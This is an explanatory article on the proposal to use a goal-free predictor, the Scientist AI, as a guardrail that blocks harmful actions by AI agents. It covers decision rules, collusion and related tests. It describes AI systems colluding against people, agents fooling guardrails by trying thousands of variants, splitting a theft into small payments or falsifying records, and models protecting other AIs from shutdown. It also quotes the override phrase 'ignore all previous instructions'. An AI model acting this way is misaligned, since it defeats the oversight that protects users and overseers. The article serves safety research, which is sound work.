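# Non-agentic AI as a guardrail for AI agents, and whether it prevents collusion between AI systems

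## What do non-agentic AI, guardrail and collusion mean?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, such as fixing a piece of software or paying a company's bills, usually over many steps. A non-agentic AI only predicts or explains. It has no goals about how the world turns out and little ability to act in it. One proposal for making agents safer is to have a non-agentic AI check an agent's actions before they take effect. The non-agentic AI estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and if the estimate is too high, the action doesn't happen. A system that checks and can block actions in this way is called a guardrail.

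The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is the proposal's main advocate. He and his colleagues call their non-agentic design the Scientist AI, and he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. As with any audit, one worry is collusion, which here means that the AI doing the checking cooperates with the AI being checked to undermine the check.

### What makes a system an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome over another, all else being equal. Affordances are the actions a system can take, which determine what it can change. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives three examples of affordances. A bathroom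 scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

Goal-directedness is the part that is hard to define. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has no goal if its training pushes it only to match the observed data as well as it can. If someone then doubles the weight on one category, the classifier acquires a preference, because that person has made an arbitrary choice about which outcome to favour. By the same test, a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text isn't goal-directed, but later training, which rewards it for answers that people like, typically makes it so.

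According to the 2025 paper, an AI needs all three parts to pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk. Fornasiere and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that removing one part substantially reduces the risk. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and cuts back the other two parts, as deliberate redundancy in case cutting one isn't enough. It can output only probabilities, which leaves it few affordances, and its training should give it no reason to prefer one state of the world to another.

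"Non-agentic" describes a component, and a system built from that component can still be an agent. A program that only grades chess moves doesn't play against anyone, but if you connect it to a board and always play the move with the highest grade, the combination is a chess player. Bengio and colleagues concede the same about their own design, since a user could keep asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed the results back in. The component itself still differs from an agent, because whether the move-grader's output is correct doesn't depend on what anyone does with the grades, whereas an agent's output depends on what that output will bring about.

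### From oracles to the Scientist AI

The older name for such a system is an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. Those answers still affect the world as soon as people rely on them, and the paper found that even an AI limited in this way raises considerable difficulties.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, considered a pessimistic case in which the oracle is an agent that earns its highest possible reward by escaping. They assumed that at least one of the answers it could give would eventually lead to its release, perhaps through manipulation, bribery or some subtler effect on events. They then looked for ways to get useful answers from such a system safely.

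In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier research as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They aim instead to train the Scientist AI so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences at all, which makes their safety argument depend on training rather than containment. They want to prevent what they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They trace it to two features of current methods. Models learn by imitating human writing, which may carry human drives along with it, and developers then reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

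A system without goals can still contain a lot of knowledge about goals, which it needs to predict what agents will do. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares such a system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

The Predictor is the central part of the design. It takes in a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. The Scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor that determines which questions to put to it and what to do with the answers.

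### A guardrail in an everyday case

Suppose a small company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. An invoice for $40,000 arrives with an unfamiliar account number on it, and the agent proposes a bank transfer. Before anything goes to the bank, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the transfer is to cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that people set beforehand, the Scaffold blocks the payment. Otherwise, the payment goes through.

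The number that comes back should be a posterior probability: the probability of a statement once the evidence has been weighed. It combines a prior, which is how plausible each explanation was beforehand, with a likelihood, which is how strongly that explanation would lead one to expect the evidence:

$$P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{explanation}) \times P(\text{explanation})}{P(\text{evidence})}$$

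Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1% of the company's invoices are forged, and that 80% of forged invoices carry a new account number, compared with 2% of genuine ones. The forgery explanation then scores 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, and the innocent one scores 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. The posterior probability of forgery is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0198), or about 29%. If paying a forged invoice always loses the money and paying a genuine one never does, the probability of harm is also about 29%.

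A system that considered only the most likely explanation would have treated the invoice as genuine and put the risk at zero. The Predictor should instead average over every explanation that fits, weighting each by its posterior probability, which Bengio and colleagues consider a safety advantage. In their design, the prior favours simple explanations. Each extra bit needed to write an explanation down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

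All this describes the target, but an actual Predictor would be a neural network that approximates the posterior, and even the exact posterior can be misleading where data are thin. When Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest in the 2026 paper, they mean that no preference about consequences shapes its answers, not that the answers are always right.

A guardrail can also be agentic. For the short term, the 2025 paper proposes adapting an existing large language model to do the checking. It proposes later replacing that model with a Scientist AI trained from scratch, because a model that learned by imitating people could have picked up human-like agency.

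### Collusion, and why anyone expects it

In the sense that matters for guardrails, collusion between AI systems means two or more systems following a joint strategy that benefits them at the expense of the people they should be serving. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that there is no universal definition. They write that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but they use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes collusion as coordinated rule-breaking for advantage. In *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, colluders are a coalition that steers the group away from its intended objective while still taking part in the common task.

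These definitions all involve coordination and somebody losing out. Intent is a more awkward criterion because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, it is hard to ascribe any intent to collude to a system as simple as a trading algorithm. Describing collusion as a strategy avoids some of this difficulty, since one can ask whether a system's behaviour depends on what the joint plan would gain without settling what, if anything, the system intends.

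Bengio and colleagues expect collusion because if two AIs can reach their goals more easily by working together at the expense of humans, then doing so is rational for both. Collusion can arise without anyone programming it, from each system competently pursuing its own objective, just as two sellers' pricing programs may each learn that keeping prices high is profitable.

In symbols, write $U_A$ and $U_B$ for how well an outcome serves the goals of systems A and B. The argument applies wherever some joint plan satisfies

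$$U_A(\text{joint}) > U_A(\text{separate}) \quad \text{and} \quad U_B(\text{joint}) > U_B(\text{separate})$$

and people bear the cost. The inequalities say nothing about how often such plans exist, or whether the two systems could find one and trust each other to carry it out. People miss shared gains all the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of this, each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, and so both end up worse off than if neither had. Bengio and colleagues suggest that superintelligent systems might escape such traps more easily than humans do, through fast communication, through tools for inspecting each other's workings, or through better reasoning about decisions. That is a conjecture about future systems, and much of the case for large-scale collusion leans on it.

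Collusion depends less on the conjecture when the two systems are copies. Multiple instances of one AI, or an AI and an improved version of itself, may share the same goals by construction, in which case they have no conflict of interest to overcome. Bengio and colleagues consider this case particularly important. Copies may also be able to cooperate without communicating. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning that some decision theorists endorse for a player who faces a near-duplicate: my opponent will probably choose as I do, so if I cooperate, my opponent will too.

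Narrow agents can have goals, but they are highly capable in only one domain and weak elsewhere. Part of their appeal is that an AI with no expertise in hacking or persuasion can't break free of human control by itself. But if narrow agents have goals of their own, such as self-preservation, one that is good at hacking and one that is good at persuasion could combine their skills. Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason why narrowness is a weaker protection than the absence of goals.

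### Four ways for the same bad payment to go through

In the earlier example, the company lost $40,000 to a forged invoice, and the guardrail returned a low probability of harm. At least four different sequences of events are consistent with these facts.

| | Why the estimate came out low | Who was following a strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collusion | The low figure was the guardrail's part in a plan that it shared with the agent | Both |
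| Correlated error | The two systems are alike, and both took the forgery for a real invoice | Neither |
| One-sided manipulation | The agent wanted the money moved and worded its request to bring the estimate down | The agent |
| Plain mistake | The guardrail had too little data on this kind of fraud and would have missed it whichever agent had asked | Neither |

Collusion and correlated error are easy to confuse. Hammond and colleagues observe that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication. Matching behaviour is therefore weak evidence of collusion, particularly between systems that learned from the same data. A lack of messages between two systems doesn't rule out collusion either, because copies of the same system might coordinate by reasoning about each other. The difference is whether the match depends on what the systems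 gain from it.

An agent can still have a motive to manipulate a guardrail that has no goals of its own, so Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Some familiar tricks may well be less effective against a Predictor. If the payment request contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", LawZero expects the Predictor to treat them as a fact about what somebody wrote, though it adds that this needs more study.

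The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers harm from the Predictor's own hidden goals, but not honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Of the four histories, then, collusion is the one that a guardrail without goals most directly addresses, because such a guardrail has no stake in the outcome that could serve as $U_B$.

### Two separate questions

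Whether the guardrail can collude with the agent it checks matters beyond the Scientist AI, because many AI safety schemes have one system test, criticise or oversee another. Hammond and colleagues warn that such schemes may fail if the systems learn to cooperate without our knowledge. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed arranging the checks among many systems so that collusion breaks down. Bengio and colleagues propose removing the guardrail's reason to collude.

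The other question is whether agents can still coordinate with each other when their guardrails are honest. Suppose the supplier also has an AI agent, which sends the invoices that the company's agent pays, and each agent has its own honest guardrail. The supplier's agent raises its prices a little every month, and the company's agent never objects because the arrangement suits the goals of both. Every invoice and payment looks ordinary, so it's unclear whether either guardrail would have grounds to block anything.

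## How does a non-agentic guardrail decide whether to block an action?

In the invoice example, the Scaffold compared the Predictor's estimate of harm with a threshold. That estimate depends on what counts as harm, which people define in safety rules written in ordinary language. These rules are often ambiguous, so the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper starts by interpreting the rule.

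Suppose the company's rule is "Never pay an unapproved supplier." This could mean only that the supplier's name must be on an approved list, or that its bank account must also be on file. The guardrail works out which readings are plausible, then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them. If that probability is above the threshold, the guardrail rejects the action.

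This procedure is strict because it uses the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of the rule, rather than an average over the readings. Suppose the name-only reading has a weight of 80% and the stricter reading 20%, and the invoice comes from an approved supplier but carries a new account number. The payment has perhaps a 1% chance of breaking the rule on the first reading, in case the list is out of date, and certainly breaks it on the second. Averaging over the readings gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208. But the probability of violating at least one reading is 1, so the guardrail blocks the payment whatever the threshold. A single far-fetched reading could therefore block many harmless actions, and how often this happens depends heavily on how much weight a reading needs to count as plausible.

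A task can continue after the guardrail rejects an action. The 2025 paper suggests handing the job to a simpler AI that is sure to stay within narrower bounds, or passing the case to a person. When the stakes are high, a second instance of the Scientist AI could check the first.

### Questions the guardrail should refuse

Some questions have no reliable answer. The probability of harm given some premise is a ratio:

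$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{premise}) = \frac{P(\text{harm and premise})}{P(\text{premise})}$$

If the premise is impossible, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and training doesn't favour any answer over another. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to detect such questions and reject them as unsafe, because something hidden could influence the output when training leaves the answer open.

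Premises that are merely very unlikely can also cause errors. Suppose an agent's request rests on a premise with a probability of one in a billion, and harm would follow in half of those cases. The correct probability of harm given the premise is 0.5, but if the Predictor underestimates the numerator (the joint probability of the premise and the harm) by 0.4 billionths, its answer drops to 0.1. A capable agent with conflicting instructions might find a convoluted scenario in which such an error gets a harmful action approved. The guardrail can therefore also refuse any question whose premise falls below some small probability, especially if harm could result.

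### The cautious hypothesis

Even when the question is sensible, averaging the predictions of different theories can hide a serious warning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, that member might be outvoted. The only way to be sure of not underestimating the danger is to use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts.

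Real hypotheses aren't equally plausible, and with enough of them there will always be one that predicts disaster. So the paper proposes looking for a hypothesis that is both alarming and plausible. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, picks the hypothesis with the largest product, and uses its harm probability as the estimate.

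Here is how this could work for the $40,000 invoice, with invented figures:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier has changed banks | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The supplier mistyped its account number | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Someone is impersonating the supplier | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 |

The products add up to about 0.033, which is the average probability of harm. With a threshold of 0.05, a guardrail that uses this average allows the payment. The cautious rule picks the impersonation hypothesis, which has the largest product (0.03), and uses that hypothesis's 0.60 probability of harm as its estimate, so it blocks the payment.

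### What the caution costs

If the figures in the table are right, about 33 of every 1,000 payments like this one would cause harm. The cautious rule blocks all of them, so it stops about 29 harmless payments for each harmful one. This is worthwhile only if a harmful payment does at least 29 times as much damage as a needless delay.

The ratio can get much worse if new evidence makes impersonation less likely while the harm probabilities stay the same. The rule keeps blocking until the posterior for impersonation drops below about 0.0044, at which point the mistyped-number hypothesis has the largest product instead. Just before that point, the average risk is only 0.6%, so the rule blocks about 166 harmless payments for each harmful one. But only four independent observations, each twice as likely if nobody is impersonating the supplier, would be enough to bring the posterior below that threshold.

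More data won't necessarily stop a guardrail from being overcautious. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories might fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They list this first among their open problems. One possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, giving the system evidence about what is safe.

The rule can also be less cautious than the average. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 0.90 and gives a harm probability of 0.04, while twenty others have posteriors of 0.005 each and all predict certain harm. Together the twenty add 0.10 to the average, bringing it to 0.136, well above the threshold of 0.05. But the rule uses the harm probability from the single hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. That is the first hypothesis, with a product of 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036, compared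 with 0.005 for each of the others. The rule's estimate is therefore 0.04, and the action goes ahead.

### What the bounds assume and guarantee

The case for the product rule is that, with enough data, its estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm. The proof is short. Write $\tau^*$ for the true hypothesis, $\tilde\tau$ for the one the rule picks, and $h$ for the harm probability that a hypothesis gives. Because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product,

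$$P(\tilde\tau \mid \text{data}) \, h(\tilde\tau) \ \geq\ P(\tau^* \mid \text{data}) \, h(\tau^*)$$

As data accumulate, the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, $\tilde\tau$ can have the larger product only if $h(\tilde\tau) \geq h(\tau^*)$.

The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is among the candidates and has a prior above zero, that the candidates are distinct and can be numbered in a list, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under these assumptions, the bound always holds after some number of observations, but the theorem doesn't specify that number. Before then, cases like the twenty-hypothesis example above can occur.

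The paper's second rule doesn't assume independence, which is a bad assumption for agents because what an agent does now affects what it observes next. You rank the hypotheses by posterior and choose a number α between 0 and 1. You keep a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the hypotheses you kept.

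In the invoice example, impersonation ranks last, and its share is 0.05 / 1.00 = 0.05. With α = 0.04, impersonation stays in, and the guardrail blocks the payment because the estimate is 0.60. With α = 0.10, impersonation drops out, the estimate falls to 0.01, and the payment goes through.

The guarantee is that if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1. But nobody knows the prior of the true hypothesis, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit of description, if the true hypothesis takes 100 bits more to write down than the simplest one, its prior is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and α has to be smaller still. With such a small α, the guardrail would keep almost every hypothesis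 that the data hadn't conclusively ruled out, and it would block almost every action.

The second rule is useful against tampering. A guardrail learns about harm from records, which an agent might interfere with. Suppose that under one hypothesis "harm" means actual harm, and under another it means whatever the records show as harm. While the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. Once someone falsifies a record, the data start to favour the second hypothesis, which is wrong. But with a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both hypotheses up to that point. If the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

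### A test on exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a visible pattern of ten ones and zeros, and the machine has a hidden pattern of the same length. An arm's average payout is the number of places where both patterns have a one, and each payout varies randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden patterns as equally likely and learns from each pull.

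If a single payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this limit at about the average payout they expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They meant this to mimic a company whose profits conflict with safety. For the comparison, they ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each.

The experiment compared four guardrails. One used the average probability of an explosion, two used the cautious rules, and the last used the true hidden pattern, which a guardrail would not normally know. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of exploding was above a threshold.

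Even the cheating guardrail let many machines explode when the threshold was 0.1, because a threshold that looks strict for one action can allow a high total risk over a long task. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The guardrail based on the average had no explosions at strict thresholds and frequent ones at looser thresholds. The second cautious rule's results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at loose thresholds. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The product rule was about as conservative as the second rule with a low α, although its assumption of independent data was false here.

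So the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer the cautious rules to the average. It also shows how weak the guarantee is in practice. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the theorem guarantees that the estimate will be high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is below zero once α is above about 0.001. The estimates did better than this bound at larger values of α, but mainly on the safer arms. For the arms that a guardrail most needs to catch, those with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

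A computer can also calculate the posterior exactly for 1,024 hypotheses, but not for hypotheses about the real world. A real-world guardrail would need a neural network to approximate the posterior, and it would have to search for the cautious hypothesis each time an agent proposed an action. The paper leaves both problems open. The experiment didn't test an agent that tries to fool the guardrail.

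### The parts of the 2026 design

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a fuller system. Before training, a step called contextualization rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. If an email reads "We have changed banks", the dataset records that someone sent this email on a certain date, but leaves open whether the supplier has changed banks. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. A guardrail needs this distinction because it should estimate whether a payment is harmful, not whether people would call it harmless.

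Once trained on this data, the Predictor can answer a question immediately, or it can first use the Explainer, a second trained component that proposes statements that might be relevant. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities. For every claim in the data, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. For the email, it must propose "The supplier has changed banks", and it might add "Someone has broken into the supplier's email account".

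Suppose the Predictor estimates a 90% chance that the supplier has changed banks. It also estimates that the payment has a 1% chance of causing harm if the supplier has changed banks, and an 80% chance if not. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089, or 8.9%. A person who disagrees with this estimate can see that it depends on whether the supplier changed banks, and can phone the supplier to check. The paper compares the immediate answers to fast, intuitive thinking and the Explainer's answers to slow, deliberate reasoning.

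The Scaffold can query the Predictor and also get proposals from an untrusted agent. The guardrail in this design is the Predictor's answers to questions about harm combined with the Scaffold's rule for acting on them, not a separate model. The Scaffold may choose between outputs by their consequences, but only according to explicit criteria that people can audit.

### The log-odds rule

The 2026 guardrail doesn't compare the probability of harm with a fixed ceiling. It compares the probability of harm if the Scaffold releases an output with the probability if the Scaffold abstains. The comparison uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

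$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{1-p_{\text{abstain}}}$$

The Scaffold withholds the output if Δ reaches a set limit, which the paper also calls α, though it is unrelated to the α in the 2024 paper. For example, if the chance of harm is 2% when the output is released and 1% when it is withheld, the log-odds are about −3.89 and −4.60, so Δ is about 0.70. The Scaffold would withhold this output with a limit of 0.5 and release it with a limit of 1. If releasing the output lowers the risk, Δ counts as zero.

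The Predictor has to treat the release as something the Scaffold does, not as evidence about the world. Normally, hearing that a payment went through might suggest that somebody had checked it. That inference would be circular here, because the guardrail itself does the checking.

Log-odds make the rule very sensitive to increases in small risks and fairly insensitive to increases in large ones. With a limit of 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold an output that raised the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 (an excess of about 2.3), but release one that raised it from 50% to 60% (an excess of about 0.41). If the harm is the same, the second output is far worse. This matters most in situations that are already dangerous, where a designer might want to add an absolute ceiling.

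The 2026 paper's rule uses the Predictor's average over hypotheses instead of searching for a cautious hypothesis, as the 2024 paper does. Designers are supposed to set the limit low enough to allow for errors. Comparing an action with abstaining can still block actions that a fixed threshold would allow. In the invoice example, the average risk of 3.3% was below the 5% threshold, so the payment was allowed. If the risk of harm from not paying is 0.1%, the excess log-odds are about 3.5, and any limit below that blocks the payment.

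This only works if doing nothing is safe. If the invoice is for the company's fire insurance, blocking the payment could do more harm than allowing it. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative default action.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the limit is 0.1, and an agent takes fifty actions that each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.09. The guardrail allows all of them, but if the increases add, they total 4.5, which is enough to raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 48%. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole run, and suggests giving the system a risk budget across its actions. It doesn't work out how to do this. Its theorem about hidden goals in the Predictor doesn't solve the problem either, because the guardrail could allow all fifty actions even if the Predictor had no hidden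 goals.

### What LawZero has built and tested

As of late 2026, most of this has been designed but not built. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

The slot-machine experiment tests the decision rules on a toy problem. As of 25 November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page lists no test of a Scientist AI guardrail, but it does list an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers blanked out part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers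 sometimes blank out activity in this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use the disturbance as a sign that it is in training. The experiment is relevant to AI safety, but it provides little evidence about whether the Scientist AI would make a good guardrail.

Much of the design depends on contextualization, which so far is a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. Nobody has shown that a Predictor trained this way would distinguish "X is true" from "someone said X" on topics where the data contain almost nothing but claims. The 2026 paper suggests tests such as asking about the same claim in both forms, or rephrasing and translating a question to see whether the answer changes. It also suggests adapting an existing language model to the new training method to get early evidence, although the full design would start from scratch.

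LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, likewise describes the experiments as proposals. It also quotes Iulian Serban, who leads research and development at LawZero, calling the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems", though it has not been tested as a guardrail.

Bengio was more modest in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He agreed the plan was to build a "scrappy" version first, and said the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't apply to it because it wouldn't meet all the conditions. He thought it would probably still be good enough as a guardrail. He also said LawZero needed to show on a small scale that its training method makes models more honest without making them less capable.

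The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a Scientist AI as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing bill, and Bengio agreed. Bengio also said that a guardrail could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. But he criticised small monitors, saying that a smarter agent could find loopholes in them. It isn't clear how much less computing power a guardrail can use before it has the same weakness.

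### When the agent hides its goals

Bengio and colleagues doubted in 2025 that a guardrail would be enough for powerful general agents. They wrote that more research was needed to know whether it could guarantee safety, "especially if the agentic AI hides its goals or behaviors". They still thought it would add a valuable line of defence, but expected that developers would also have to constrain the agent's design to get stronger guarantees.

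A guardrail that rarely makes mistakes can still fail when an agent searches for them. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000. That's a good record if proposals arrive at random, but an agent that tries 10,000 versions of a harmful plan has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent. An agent that learns from past rejections could do better. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect and there will always be some way around it.

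He proposes two remedies. The first is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject any question for which the estimated reliability is too low. This should catch many of the strange cases that an agent might exploit, although the estimate could also be wrong.

The second is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as one neural network that answers both kinds of question. The developers could then keep the agent from optimising its plans where the guardrail is uncertain. This requires control over both systems, which LawZero won't have at first, because the guardrail's first job is to check agents that other companies have built.

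## Why might a predictor without goals be unable to collude?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared a dishonest guardrail to a corruptible prison guard. To bribe a guard, you have to offer something the guard wants. Similarly, an agent could bargain with a guardrail that had learned to seek approval or preserve itself. The Scientist AI is intended to have no goals, in the hope that an agent would have nothing to offer it.

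A guardrail with no preferences values every outcome equally, so it cannot value a joint plan more than acting separately. But it is hard to show that a trained network really has no preferences. In an earlier version of their introduction, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, but they changed this to "is given no stake" in the text dated 14 July 2026. The second wording is more careful, because training without any reward for outcomes can still accidentally produce a network that favours some of them. Their main theorem is meant to limit the probability of this happening.

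### No memory between questions

The Predictor is also supposed to be stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier questions and each answer depends only on the current one. In the post that launched LawZero, Bengio described the goal as a "memoryless and state-less" AI.

Suppose an agent tries to empty the company's account through twenty modest payments. A human accomplice in the accounts department would remember approving the first nine and recognise the tenth as part of the scheme. The accomplice could also expect a share of the money and stop helping if it didn't arrive. The Predictor can't do any of this by itself, because it assesses the tenth payment with no record of the first nine.

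But a useful guardrail needs some of that history. Each of the twenty payments looks harmless on its own, so the Scaffold may have to include past queries in the context it gives the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues allow for. Some plans would also work even if the Predictor remembered nothing. If it underestimated the risk of every invoice whose number ends in 7, an agent that discovered this could exploit it repeatedly. So statelessness is only an extra safeguard, and the argument depends mostly on how the Predictor is trained.

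### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training never selects or rewards a system for what its outputs cause in the world. The score being optimized, the updates to the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the effects of deploying the Predictor's answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers assumed an oracle would have to learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its later predictions could gain by giving a false answer today, if that answer led people to buy it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. An agent could easily get such an oracle to collude by offering it either of those things. The Predictor instead learns only from a fixed dataset about the past.

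A predictor without goals still has to forecast consequences to be useful as a guardrail. Training scores these forecasts by how closely they match the posterior. Two forecasts that match it equally well get the same score, even if releasing one would lead to a disaster and releasing the other wouldn't.

A developer can easily break the rule without noticing. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of a guardrail, deploys each for a week and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. Customers complain when a guardrail blocks their payments, so this favours versions that underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection. Under their rule, anything learned after deployment can be used only as an ordinary record in a new dataset for a new training run. Following this rule could be hard for a company that normally picks the version of a product that does best with customers.

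They also define the rule mathematically. Take two future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely and swap their labels everywhere, leaving the past alone. Call this relabelling σ. If $Q$ is a Predictor, then $\sigma Q$ is the Predictor that treats each outcome as $Q$ treats its counterpart. Training is consequence-invariant if

$$P(\sigma Q_{\text{next}} \mid \sigma Q_{\text{now}}) = P(Q_{\text{next}} \mid Q_{\text{now}})$$

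for every such relabelling. In other words, training can't prefer a Predictor that favours one outcome to a Predictor that favours its counterpart.

In one example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and its forecast affects that chance. Within limits, a forecast of 70% makes the chance 70%. To steer the marker to +5, a Predictor would forecast a chance above 50% whenever the marker was below 5, including at both 3 and −3. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this because left and right are mirror images here, so if it forecasts 70% at 3, it must forecast 30% at −3.

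It could still steer the marker to 0 by leaning left at 3 and right at −3, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore covers only outcomes with an equally likely counterpart, and Bengio and colleagues say they haven't analysed how many real outcomes have one. "The agent avoids being shut down", for example, has no obvious counterpart.

The requirement also applies to the training process, not to every Predictor it produces. A half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues add that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that they are still working out how the mathematical definition relates to the plain-language rule.

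### Turning goals in the text into evidence

A network can also pick up goals by imitating people. One example relevant to collusion is "peer preservation", which *AI Safety* (2026) describes as AI models breaking safety rules to protect other AIs, although this doesn't help with the user's task. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that rewards don't explain this behaviour well, but that protecting others like yourself is very human. A guardrail that had learned the same behaviour might treat an agent leniently without any agreement between them.

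Marking claims, part of the contextualization step, should prevent this. If a story in the training data has one robot hide another from the engineers who want to switch it off, an ordinary language model learns to continue the story by producing the next step in the hiding. The Predictor instead receives a record that a certain author published these words in a certain year, and its task is to explain why. The explanation may well involve the author's or a character's goals, but the Predictor treats them as facts about the world to infer.

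Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the difference with an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Each repetition makes an ordinary model more likely to say so too. If the claims are marked, each repetition only teaches the Predictor more about the people who make them.

According to Bengio, the verified facts in the training data mainly serve to teach the network the form of a factual question, which people can then use to ask about other subjects. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether this would carry over to psychology and politics, where few facts are verified. Bengio replied that if it didn't, the Predictor's probabilities would stay far from 0 and 1. A guardrail would then block too much, which is inconvenient but fairly safe.

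A more worrying failure is that the Predictor, when asked "Is this safe?", might confidently answer "Would people say this is safe?" instead. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio (2025) which part of the programme might prove hardest. He named a version of this problem in which the meanings of the network's unobserved variables drift. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested developing tests for it.

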